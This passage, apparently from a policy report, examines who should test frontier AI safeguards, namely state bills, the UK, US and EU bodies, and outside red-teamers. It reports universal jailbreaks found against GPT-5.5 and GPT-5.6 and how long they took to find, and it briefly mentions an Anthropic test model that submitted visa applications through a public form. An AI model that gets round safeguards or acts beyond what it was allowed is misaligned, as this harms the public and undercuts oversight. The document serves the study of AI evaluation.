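| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | Nobody yet; a legislative commission is to study licensing | Nobody yet |
| California AB 1, the ASSURE Act | Introduced on 7 December | The legislature in part; developers still write their own frameworks | Evaluators assigned by the state |

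SB 813 comes closest to Fathom's model, and Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* names Fathom as the bill's sponsor. The membership of the working groups will matter, since a group full of developers' employees would produce a standard that was public in name only. AB 1405 complements SB 813 by banning unregistered people and firms from offering or conducting AI audits. In Virginia, the commission's work could lead to a licensing bill in early 2027.

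Under the ASSURE Act, the state would choose a developer's auditor, so the developer could not shop for a lenient one. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes evaluators whom the state would assign to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research. Companies would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. They would report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in immediate danger. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

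Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly supports the bill, provided some technical problems are fixed, and describes it as California's SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". He notes that it lowers the training threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the level Sacks objected to in October, although the heaviest duties apply only above the spending limit. The legislature's work begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as it stands, its ban on new state rules about outside evaluation would probably prevent California from embedding those evaluators.

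## The case for testing by government

Under the ASSURE Act, California would choose the evaluators who work inside a developer. Supporters of testing by government would go further and make the evaluators public employees who answer to ministers or a legislature. The UK, the United States and the European Union all have bodies that could do this work, but in late 2026 only the European one has the legal power to demand access to a model.

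### What a public tester can offer

The biologists who wrote the harmful requests for Larch's audit worked from published science. A government also has intelligence about what terrorists and hostile states have tried, and its weapons scientists know which steps most people fail at. A tester with that knowledge could ask Larch's model about the steps that matter most, and could recognise when a fluent reply contains a mistake that would ruin the attempt or when an unimpressive one supplies the information an attacker lacks. Private auditors could see such material only if their staff had security clearances, and no government would publish it in a specification.

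A government tester also can't lose business by being thorough, whereas a private auditor could lose Larch to a more lenient competitor.

Supporters also appeal to democracy. Someone has to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is tolerable. The people who would suffer from a released pathogen have no say in what Larch or its auditor decides, but they can at least vote against a government. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a safety regime should not depend on which chief executive is in charge. But she does not trust intelligence officials and industry advisers to do much better, and would rather fund independent institutes at universities and non-profits.

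Only a government can order a company to stop selling a model, though a private auditor can refuse to certify it. The FRONTIER Act would leave that power with the Secretary of Commerce, even though private independent verification organizations would do the testing.

None of the three existing bodies has all these advantages.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | Directorate of a government department | Unit of a standards agency, with no duties fixed by statute | Part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act |
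| Can it demand a model? | No | No | Yes, if the model is on the EU market |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| What it judges by | Its own judgement, with published principles but no pass mark | Its own judgement | Published legal duties, in general terms that leave much to its judgement |

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 inside what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which works out at a little under $90 million a year.

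AISI measures what models can do and how well their safeguards work. It publishes research and a report on trends in frontier AI, and it recently compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models. The public often learns of its findings about a particular model from the system card, a document the developer writes and releases with the model, so AISI does not fully control how those findings are presented. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list vulnerabilities that AISI found.

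AISI has influence but no regulatory powers. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. These links help AISI learn from the intelligence services, which is one of the main arguments for testing by government.

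### CAISI and the classified benchmark

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests American models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

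The following month, President Trump gave other agencies the leading role in a new system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told officials to build a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

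The benchmark tests capability. If Larch 2 and Alder's model were equally good at breaking into computer networks, both would get the same designation, even if Larch 2 had a strong filter and Alder's model had none. The order does not mention biological weapons or require anyone to test safeguards. Its threshold may be a written standard fixed before testing, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is demanding.

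In October, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, the White House's AI task force declared that AI companies must report and remedy such incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the task force's statement specified no penalties. At a meeting on 15 October, the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

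### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office a much stronger legal position. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale misuse. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026.

Under Article 92 of the act, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents provided do not settle whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also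 restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's August revenue rate, a 3% fine would be nearly $2 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The act requires developers to test their models as an adversary would, but it does not specify how many hours of such testing a biology filter must withstand. A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail. An official evaluating Larch's filter would therefore start from a published duty but would still have to judge how much resistance is enough.

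The AI Office's powers also depend on a model being on the European market. If Larch sold a model only to American customers, or used it only in its own laboratory, the AI Office would have little basis for demanding the model. AISI and CAISI can test a model weeks before release, but only if the developer agrees.

### The dispute over AISI's access

That agreement broke down in Britain in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to give more partners access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that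 the decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports the responses. A senior US official said that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether either would have shared its models with AISI if the White House had not made the request.

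The administration reversed its request within three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported the reversal on 12 October, and the UK government announced the same day that AISI would keep testing models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan (2026) quotes him as saying he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

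AISI lost access without anyone breaking a law. It had no legal way to regain that access, and its staff and budget could not help. The reversal allowed American companies to share their models but did not require them to. A tester that relies on voluntary access also has a reason to soften its reports, because a developer that dislikes a harsh one can decline to submit its next model. Nothing in this dispute suggests that AISI had softened a report.

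A government can still test models well with their developers' consent. Developers had given AISI early access for years, and a willing company can provide engineers, logs and unfiltered versions of a model faster than a court could force it to. But a government that relies on consent cannot promise the public that it will test every dangerous model. Britain could pass a law requiring AISI's approval before a model goes on sale in the UK, but that law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations.

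### Political control

A government tester does not depend on the company's fee, but it does depend on the government. In 2026 CAISI had a turbulent few months:

- In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked.
- In May the Commerce Department took details of the newest testing agreements off its website without explanation.
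- In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.
- In July Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

Fall's resignation is weak evidence of interference, because people leave jobs for many reasons. The removal of Burns and the halt to publication are much stronger evidence. Neither shows that officials altered a test result, but the public would find it hard to detect an altered result in an unpublished report.

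The government also seems to have given its testers' results little weight when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable earlier in 2026. CAISI had apparently tested the blocked model a few days before it went offline, but Transformer describes the decision as the product of a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. So a government can have skilled testers and the power to stop a release without basing its use of that power on the tests.

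Developers can also influence a state tester without paying it. President Trump was due to sign a broader version of his executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). A company that could not persuade CAISI's biologists to shorten a test might still persuade the president to narrow the programme.

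Supporters of government testing reply that Congress should set out the tester's duties in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would give CAISI a legal basis, making it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI or ignore its duties. The act would protect CAISI's independence only if it also restricted the dismissal of CAISI's director and required publication.

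Supporters of government testing can also point out that licensed private auditors would still face political pressure, since an Under Secretary of Commerce would grant and revoke their licences. That is true, but silencing several firms that have a legal duty to publish would be harder than silencing one office.

### Secrecy

Some secrecy is necessary. Larch's auditor kept its test requests private, and a list of requests based on intelligence about real plots would be far more sensitive. But the American system keeps much more than the test requests secret. Officials finalised the framework for testing models in August, and the White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

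The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and experience with classified work, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

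This would be an improvement, because a second team could discover that a test was badly designed. But the centres work for the same agencies whose tests they would check, so they would be independent of Larch but much less independent of the government. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House in June to let CAISI and the NSA work together and to allow publication where possible. He noted that CAISI's public reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A government could take the same approach to safeguards by publishing the pass mark, the hours of red-teaming and the result, and classifying only the requests and the successful attacks.

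### Promoting an industry while checking it

CAISI's parent department exists to encourage economic growth, and CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway takes this as evidence that CAISI is not an independent evaluator. An official who wants American AI companies to sell more abroad may not welcome a report that one of them has a weak biology filter. AISI has a similar problem, since its department also promotes Britain's technology sector.

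Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, the Department of War or the State Department. Each has useful expertise, but a department that buys AI for the armed forces also has an interest in a model's success. A separate agency would better avoid this conflict of interest. Until 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then abolished it and gave regulation to a new, separate commission.

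### Money, staff and time

CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, including half of a two-year loan. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so all of that money would pay for at most 15 audits a year. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted to authorise more, but a procedural rule stopped them.

The agencies responsible for the classified benchmark have problems too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three, has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Hatheway adds that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where pay is higher.

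The 30 days in the executive order may also be too short. Larch needed three versions of its filter to pass. If each of the three rounds of testing took five days and each of the two repairs took nine, the process would last 33 days. A government tester could find the first jailbreak in 30 days but might not be able to confirm that the final repair worked.

AISI is the best evidence against these objections. It has recruited from leading developers while remaining part of a ministry, so low pay and slow hiring are not inevitable in government. But its budget is tiny compared with those of the companies it tests. A public tester might do best to examine the few most capable models itself and leave the rest to licensed auditors.

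### Several governments, one model

Larch could face tests in London, Washington and Brussels, each with different attackers and a different standard for passing. Its engineers would have to support three red teams, and each additional tester with access to an unfiltered model would give thieves another target. AISI and CAISI have agreed to share research and testing, which could reduce the duplication. The White House's September request shows the limits of that agreement, since US officials wanted to finish their own tests before AISI began.

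Some duplication between governments is useful. When the administration stopped CAISI from publishing, AISI could still publish. Two teams may also find different weaknesses, and a developer would find it harder to win over two governments than one. Costs would fall if one country could accept another's result, but each would first need to know what a pass meant in the other's test. The International Network's guide for evaluators doesn't cover safeguards, so the governments would have to agree on their own specification for them.

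## Whether outside testers find what developers miss

The case for outside testers, public or private, is much weaker if a developer's own staff would have found the same weaknesses. The best evidence on this comes from AISI's and CAISI's work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 and 2026. Both institutes found serious problems in systems that the companies were also testing themselves, but it is harder to show that the institutes found these problems because they were outsiders.

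### What the institutes found in 2025

In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI learn how the system worked, and it then attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Because these were flaws in the product's security, they are weak evidence of how well OpenAI tests a biology filter.

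AISI's work bears more directly on misuse. In May 2025 it began attacking the biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. OpenAI also turned off account bans. The two teams met about once a week. Whenever AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI tried again. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others to retrain its classifiers or correct how it enforced its policies. The work continued through both releases, in July and August, and OpenAI does not say how many of the fixes came before the releases.

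Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It also gave them a list of vulnerabilities it already knew about, so they had good reason to look for new ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found vulnerabilities before and after release, but gives no total. Anthropic patched some of them. It redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. It was still working on another when it published the account.

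The institutes' own accounts are much shorter. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirms that CAISI helped identify security issues. Both accounts refer readers to the companies' posts for details. The companies have little reason to exaggerate their failures, so the problems they describe are probably real, but they may have left others out.

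### OpenAI's results beside AISI's

Two OpenAI system cards from 2026 report both the company's own results and an outside tester's. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work, and that it succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not check the final safeguards. OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with other outside red-teamers, and reports that the launch version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak from those campaigns.

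The comparison is more detailed in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search | More than 700,000 hours of computing on a single chip, or its equivalent | The best universal jailbreak completed 10% of the tasks in a cyber benchmark at first, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards |
| Four private red teams | More than a month, starting on 3 June | OpenAI gives no count, but says it mitigated all the findings before launch |
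| AISI | Several rounds; OpenAI gives no total hours | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

OpenAI's search used the equivalent of a thousand chips running for about a month. But the fall from 10% to zero applies only to the best attack that search had found, and AISI found others. AISI's jailbreaks also seemed not to reduce the model's performance on public tests of hacking ability. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

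This is good evidence that OpenAI's own testing was incomplete, but it is hard to say by how much. AISI ran its rounds of testing while OpenAI was still improving the safeguards, when some weaknesses were to be expected. OpenAI also does not say whether its staff already knew about any of the weaknesses AISI used.

In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic also reports results from both internal and external red-teaming of its cyber safeguards.

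OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the model's own refusals, which are one layer of its protection. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra bases its claim of greater robustness on outside as well as internal testing. The percentages are still self-assessed, and GPT-5.6 showed that a good score against known attacks can miss a lot.

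### How long it takes to find a universal jailbreak

UK AISI has tested safeguards from most of the leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that it found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, though the effort required varied widely. The report compares two unnamed systems, released six months apart, on their safeguards against biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

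Two systems are not much evidence of a trend, though the UK government announced the report with the comment that "huge strides are being made". If experts find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, the time to the first one is partly luck, and two equally strong safeguards would produce times that differ by a factor of k or more with probability 2/(1 + k). For a factor of 40, that is about one time in 20. The difference is probably real, especially since the second system resisted the publicly known methods, but the true factor could be much smaller or larger than 40.

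Progress was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems. UK AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak a system for other harmful requests than for biological misuse. Models that anyone can download were especially hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards. More capable models were not reliably safer either. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

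By late October 2026 AISI had not published a second trends report, so the later figures come from individual system cards. The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the "hours" for GPT-5.6 concern cyber misuse, so they can't be added to a trend for biology, and they don't show whether OpenAI's cyber safeguards improved between April and July. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. That could still be true even though AISI broke them quickly, because AISI's testers had more practice with OpenAI's systems by then and could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced.

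Better tools can also reduce the number of expert hours needed to break a safeguard, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

An ordinary attacker, on the other hand, would need longer than these times. OpenAI reports AISI's view that, by the end of the 2025 work, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have triggered many warnings and probably lost their account. AISI could continue because OpenAI had turned the bans off.

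### When outside testers find nothing

Outside testers do not always succeed. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published on 29 July 2026, FAR.AI reports testing four models under identical conditions. It could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks.

That was less than three weeks after OpenAI reported AISI's universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have closed enough weaknesses in the meantime to stop FAR.AI's attacks. FAR.AI may also have used weaker methods, a smaller budget or less inside information than AISI. Its result supports the claim that the attacks it tried, within its budget, did not work on the version it tested. The same tests broke two other companies' models, so the result also supports a comparison with those models. It does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal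 jailbreak, just as a clean run on Larch's filter could not show that the filter's failure rate was zero.

FAR.AI showed that Grok and Gemini were easy to break, but xAI and Google may already have known this and released the models anyway. If so, FAR.AI did not find anything the developers had missed, but its testing was still useful because it told the public something the developers had not.

### Better testers or just more of them

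Suppose Larch's engineers spend a month attacking their filter and find six weaknesses. An outside team then spends another month and finds four more. Larch's engineers might have found the same four with a second month, and so might a different team inside Larch. None of the published cases tests either possibility, so they show that more testing finds more problems, but not that outsiders are better at finding them.

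Outsiders may still add something, such as a government's knowledge of threats or a fresh look at the designers' assumptions. Anthropic credits the institutes with challenging its assumptions about what evidence it needed and with finding specific flaws. But both companies say that deep access made the testing more effective. Much of what the institutes found may therefore have depended on information from insiders, and an auditor with less help might find less.

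The published cases are probably not typical. The developers chose to invite these testers, and companies that invite a government red team may have better safeguards than those that don't. OpenAI has to approve what its outside assessors publish, so some embarrassing results may never have appeared, though it did publish AISI's unflattering verdict on GPT-5.6. Some tests in which outsiders worked for weeks and found nothing the company didn't know may also have gone unpublished, which would make outsiders look more productive than they are.

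### Whether anyone fixed the standard first

None of these accounts describes a test against a complete outside specification with a pass mark fixed in advance, though some of the tests had parts of one. For GPT-5.5, AISI used malicious requests supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI's other red-teamers used prompts and marking guides that either came from OpenAI or followed its classification of biological risks. For GPT-5.6, the private teams had to get forbidden answers to several examples before a jailbreak counted as universal. These rules define a successful attack, but they do not specify how many attacks must succeed, or how quickly, for the safeguard to fail the test.

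OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make an attacker spend "considerable time and effort" to find one. AISI often needed only hours, though it had help that no attacker would have. OpenAI gives no number for "considerable", so it is unclear whether this result meets its aim. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model.

FAR.AI came closer, because it applied the same conditions to four companies and published a minimum standard for safeguards. But it built the standard from defences that developers were already using, and published it together with the results, so outsiders could not confirm that it had set the standard before it had the results.

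Without an agreed standard, people can also dispute whether a test found anything. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic had found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Anthropic's written account of what Fable 5 should block includes penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a client's systems to find weaknesses. A method that got Fable 5 to help with this would break Anthropic's rule, but an outside standard might treat the same help as harmless, or even as something the model should provide.

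### A study that would settle the question

In the cheapest useful study, a developer would list every weakness its staff had found and give the list to a third party before outside testers arrived. The testers would work without seeing it, and the third party would then compare it with the testers' own list.

Suppose Larch's list has 20 weaknesses and the outsiders find 12, of which three are on the list. Larch missed the other nine. The overlap also helps estimate how many weaknesses neither team has found. The outsiders found three of Larch's 20, or 15%. If they found the same share of all the weaknesses, there are about 80 in total. The two teams have found 29, so about 51 remain. If the lists had shared ten weaknesses instead of three, the estimated total would be 24, and only two would remain. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting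 how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the weaknesses that are easy to find.

Testers who can't see the sealed list will waste time rediscovering some of the vulnerabilities on it. Anthropic helped its testers by telling them which vulnerabilities it already knew. A developer that seals its list could still reveal it halfway through the test, once the third party had recorded the overlap.

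Sealed lists would show what developers miss, but not whether outsiders are better testers. Finding that out would take a controlled trial with three groups: red-teamers employed by developers, outsiders with the same access, and outsiders with only a customer's access. Everyone would attack the same safeguards, which would stay unchanged during the trial, and would have the same number of hours and be offered the same bonus. The organisers would publish the definition of success beforehand and every result afterwards, and the graders would not know which group's attack had produced each reply.

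The trial would have to be fairly large, because luck strongly affects how long a discovery takes. If discoveries come at a steady rate, each group would need about 33 testers for an 80% chance of detecting that one group was twice as fast as another. At forty hours each, the three groups would need just under 4,000 hours in total, and more if many testers found nothing in that time. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns on its biological safeguards in 2025, so the amount of work is not prohibitive, though several developers would have to lend their staff. Because those staff would have no release date to meet, the trial would compare the groups' skill. Only sealed lists from real releases could show what developers miss when they are in a hurry.

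## Whether a standard can be written before the model exists

An audit, like a trial of red-teamers, needs a definition of success before it starts. Writing the standard in advance stops a developer from changing the pass mark after seeing the score. But an advance standard for AI has to cover models that nobody has built yet, and sceptics such as the Hyperdimensional essayist expect it to be irrelevant within months.

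Suppose a public body had written Larch's specification a year before Larch 2 existed. By the time of the audit, testers might have software that finds jailbreaks much faster, which would make forty hours of attack a harder test than the body intended. Larch might also have trained its filter on the kinds of question it expected in the test, so passing would be weak evidence that the filter works on other questions. The public body could avoid both problems by requiring only "robust" safeguards, but that would let Larch decide what "robust" means, as Alder did with "timely".

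### Testing encryption under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. Federal agencies have to use modules that meet it when they encrypt sensitive information. NIST publishes the standard, and NIST's *Modules In Process* describes how a module gets its certificate:

1. The vendor hires an accredited private laboratory and gives it the module and its documents.
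2. The laboratory tests the module against a published list of test requirements.
3. The laboratory sends NIST the results and a signed letter recommending approval, and NIST collects any fee.
4. NIST makes a quick first check, and the laboratory answers any comments and resubmits.
5. NIST's reviewers examine the documents and send more comments, which may oblige the laboratory to do further tests.
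6. After a final review, NIST assigns a certificate number and publishes it.

The builder, the tester and the standard-setter are therefore separate, as Fathom recommends for AI, and government staff check every laboratory's work.

That last check caused a long queue. By early 2024, only 19 modules had passed since NIST began reviewing them under the new standard in 2022, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST responded with interim certificates. atsec's *The NCCoE’s Automation of CMVP* explains that these last two years instead of five and follow a less rigorous review, so the queue weakened the check. Celi, Calis and colleagues acknowledge in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that reviews have "struggled to keep pace" with the number of modules and the speed of software releases.

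The queue has since shrunk. Lawlor (2025), in slides for a testing laboratory, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) showed 183 modules on 23 November 2026. Of the 174 it described, about 70 were under review and about 50 were waiting for the laboratory to deal with comments. Only 12 were waiting for a reviewer, and eight of those had joined that stage in the previous four weeks. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the wait for a reviewer at close to two years, but this estimate is undated and fits the November list badly.

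The whole process can still take many months. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, announced that the software company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May and expected a certificate before the end of the year. Six months later, the module was still in the comment stage, and in that time OpenAI had gone from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2.

FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the US standard for cryptographic modules, dated from 2001, and NIST planned to accept certificates under it for new purchases until September 2026. An encryption standard can last that long partly because a laboratory can give a module a known message and key and check that the output is correct. Nobody can write a similar list of correct outputs for an AI safety filter, because attackers keep changing their methods.

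Even in cryptography, a certificate covers only what the standard requires the laboratory to test. In 2017 researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that some Infineon chips generated encryption keys that an attacker could work out. Products containing the faulty code had passed evaluations under two standards, FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria.

### Vendor targets and public profiles in Common Criteria

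Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory evaluates each product against a Security Target, a document in which the vendor lists the threats the product should counter, the conditions it assumes and the security functions it provides. A vendor that writes this document from scratch can leave out whatever it doesn't want tested. For example, a firewall maker might omit remote administration, and the laboratory could then approve the firewall without attacking that feature.

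A Protection Profile sets requirements for a whole class of products, such as firewalls. A government agency or a group of customers, laboratories and vendors may write one. A vendor that claims to meet a profile still writes a Security Target for its own product, which must include the profile's requirements. Buyers can then compare firewalls that meet the same profile, because they have passed the same tests.

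Evaluating a product against its vendor's own Security Target resembles auditing a developer's compliance with its own frontier AI framework. A Protection Profile, by contrast, is an outside specification, and it can be written before the product exists. Next year's firewalls will have to meet a profile written by people who have never seen them. Those people could write it because they know what a firewall is for and who attacks it.

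The US scheme, which the National Security Agency oversees, began moving to Protection Profiles in about 2009 and gradually stopped accepting evaluations that rested only on a vendor's own target. Under the old system, vendors had competed for a high Evaluation Assurance Level, a grade from 1 to 7 for how thoroughly a laboratory had examined a product. Like the AI Assurance Levels, these grades measured confidence in the result, not how demanding the requirements were. The paperwork for a high grade could take so long that the product was out of date by the time it was certified. The agency wanted faster evaluations with specific tests that any laboratory could repeat.

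A public profile can still be too weak. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002 against a profile that the National Security Agency had written. That profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed" community of users and protected against casual or accidental breaches. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Windows 2000 did meet the profile, but the profile didn't cover the kind of attacker that a computer connected to the internet faces.

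### How precise the standards for AI are

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing AI has to a Protection Profile. Nine chairs and vice-chairs, whom the European Commission appointed as independent experts, led the drafting over nine months, with comments from developers, civil society and other specialists. Companies can sign the code voluntarily as a way of complying with the AI Act.

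The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires signatories to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks. It sets no failure rate, hours of red-teaming or limit on false alarms. Each company defines its own measurable tiers of risk, decides which safeguards each tier needs and justifies its view that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also allow a safety margin in case someone gets round the safeguards. The company therefore writes the first version of its own standard, though the AI Office receives the justification and can challenge it.

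The drafters were more precise about other matters. Companies must protect their models from thieves as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The drafters could have been as specific about the attacker a biology filter must withstand. Larch's specification describes a novice with $30,000 and a few weeks. That description does not depend on how Larch 2 works, so a public body could have written it years earlier.

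On outside testing, the chapter goes further than American law. Companies must use qualified external evaluators who do not depend on them financially. Evaluators should get adequate time, which the chapter puts at 20 working days or more for most tests, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. There are two exemptions:

- The model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or safer.
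- The company has looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and has not found one.

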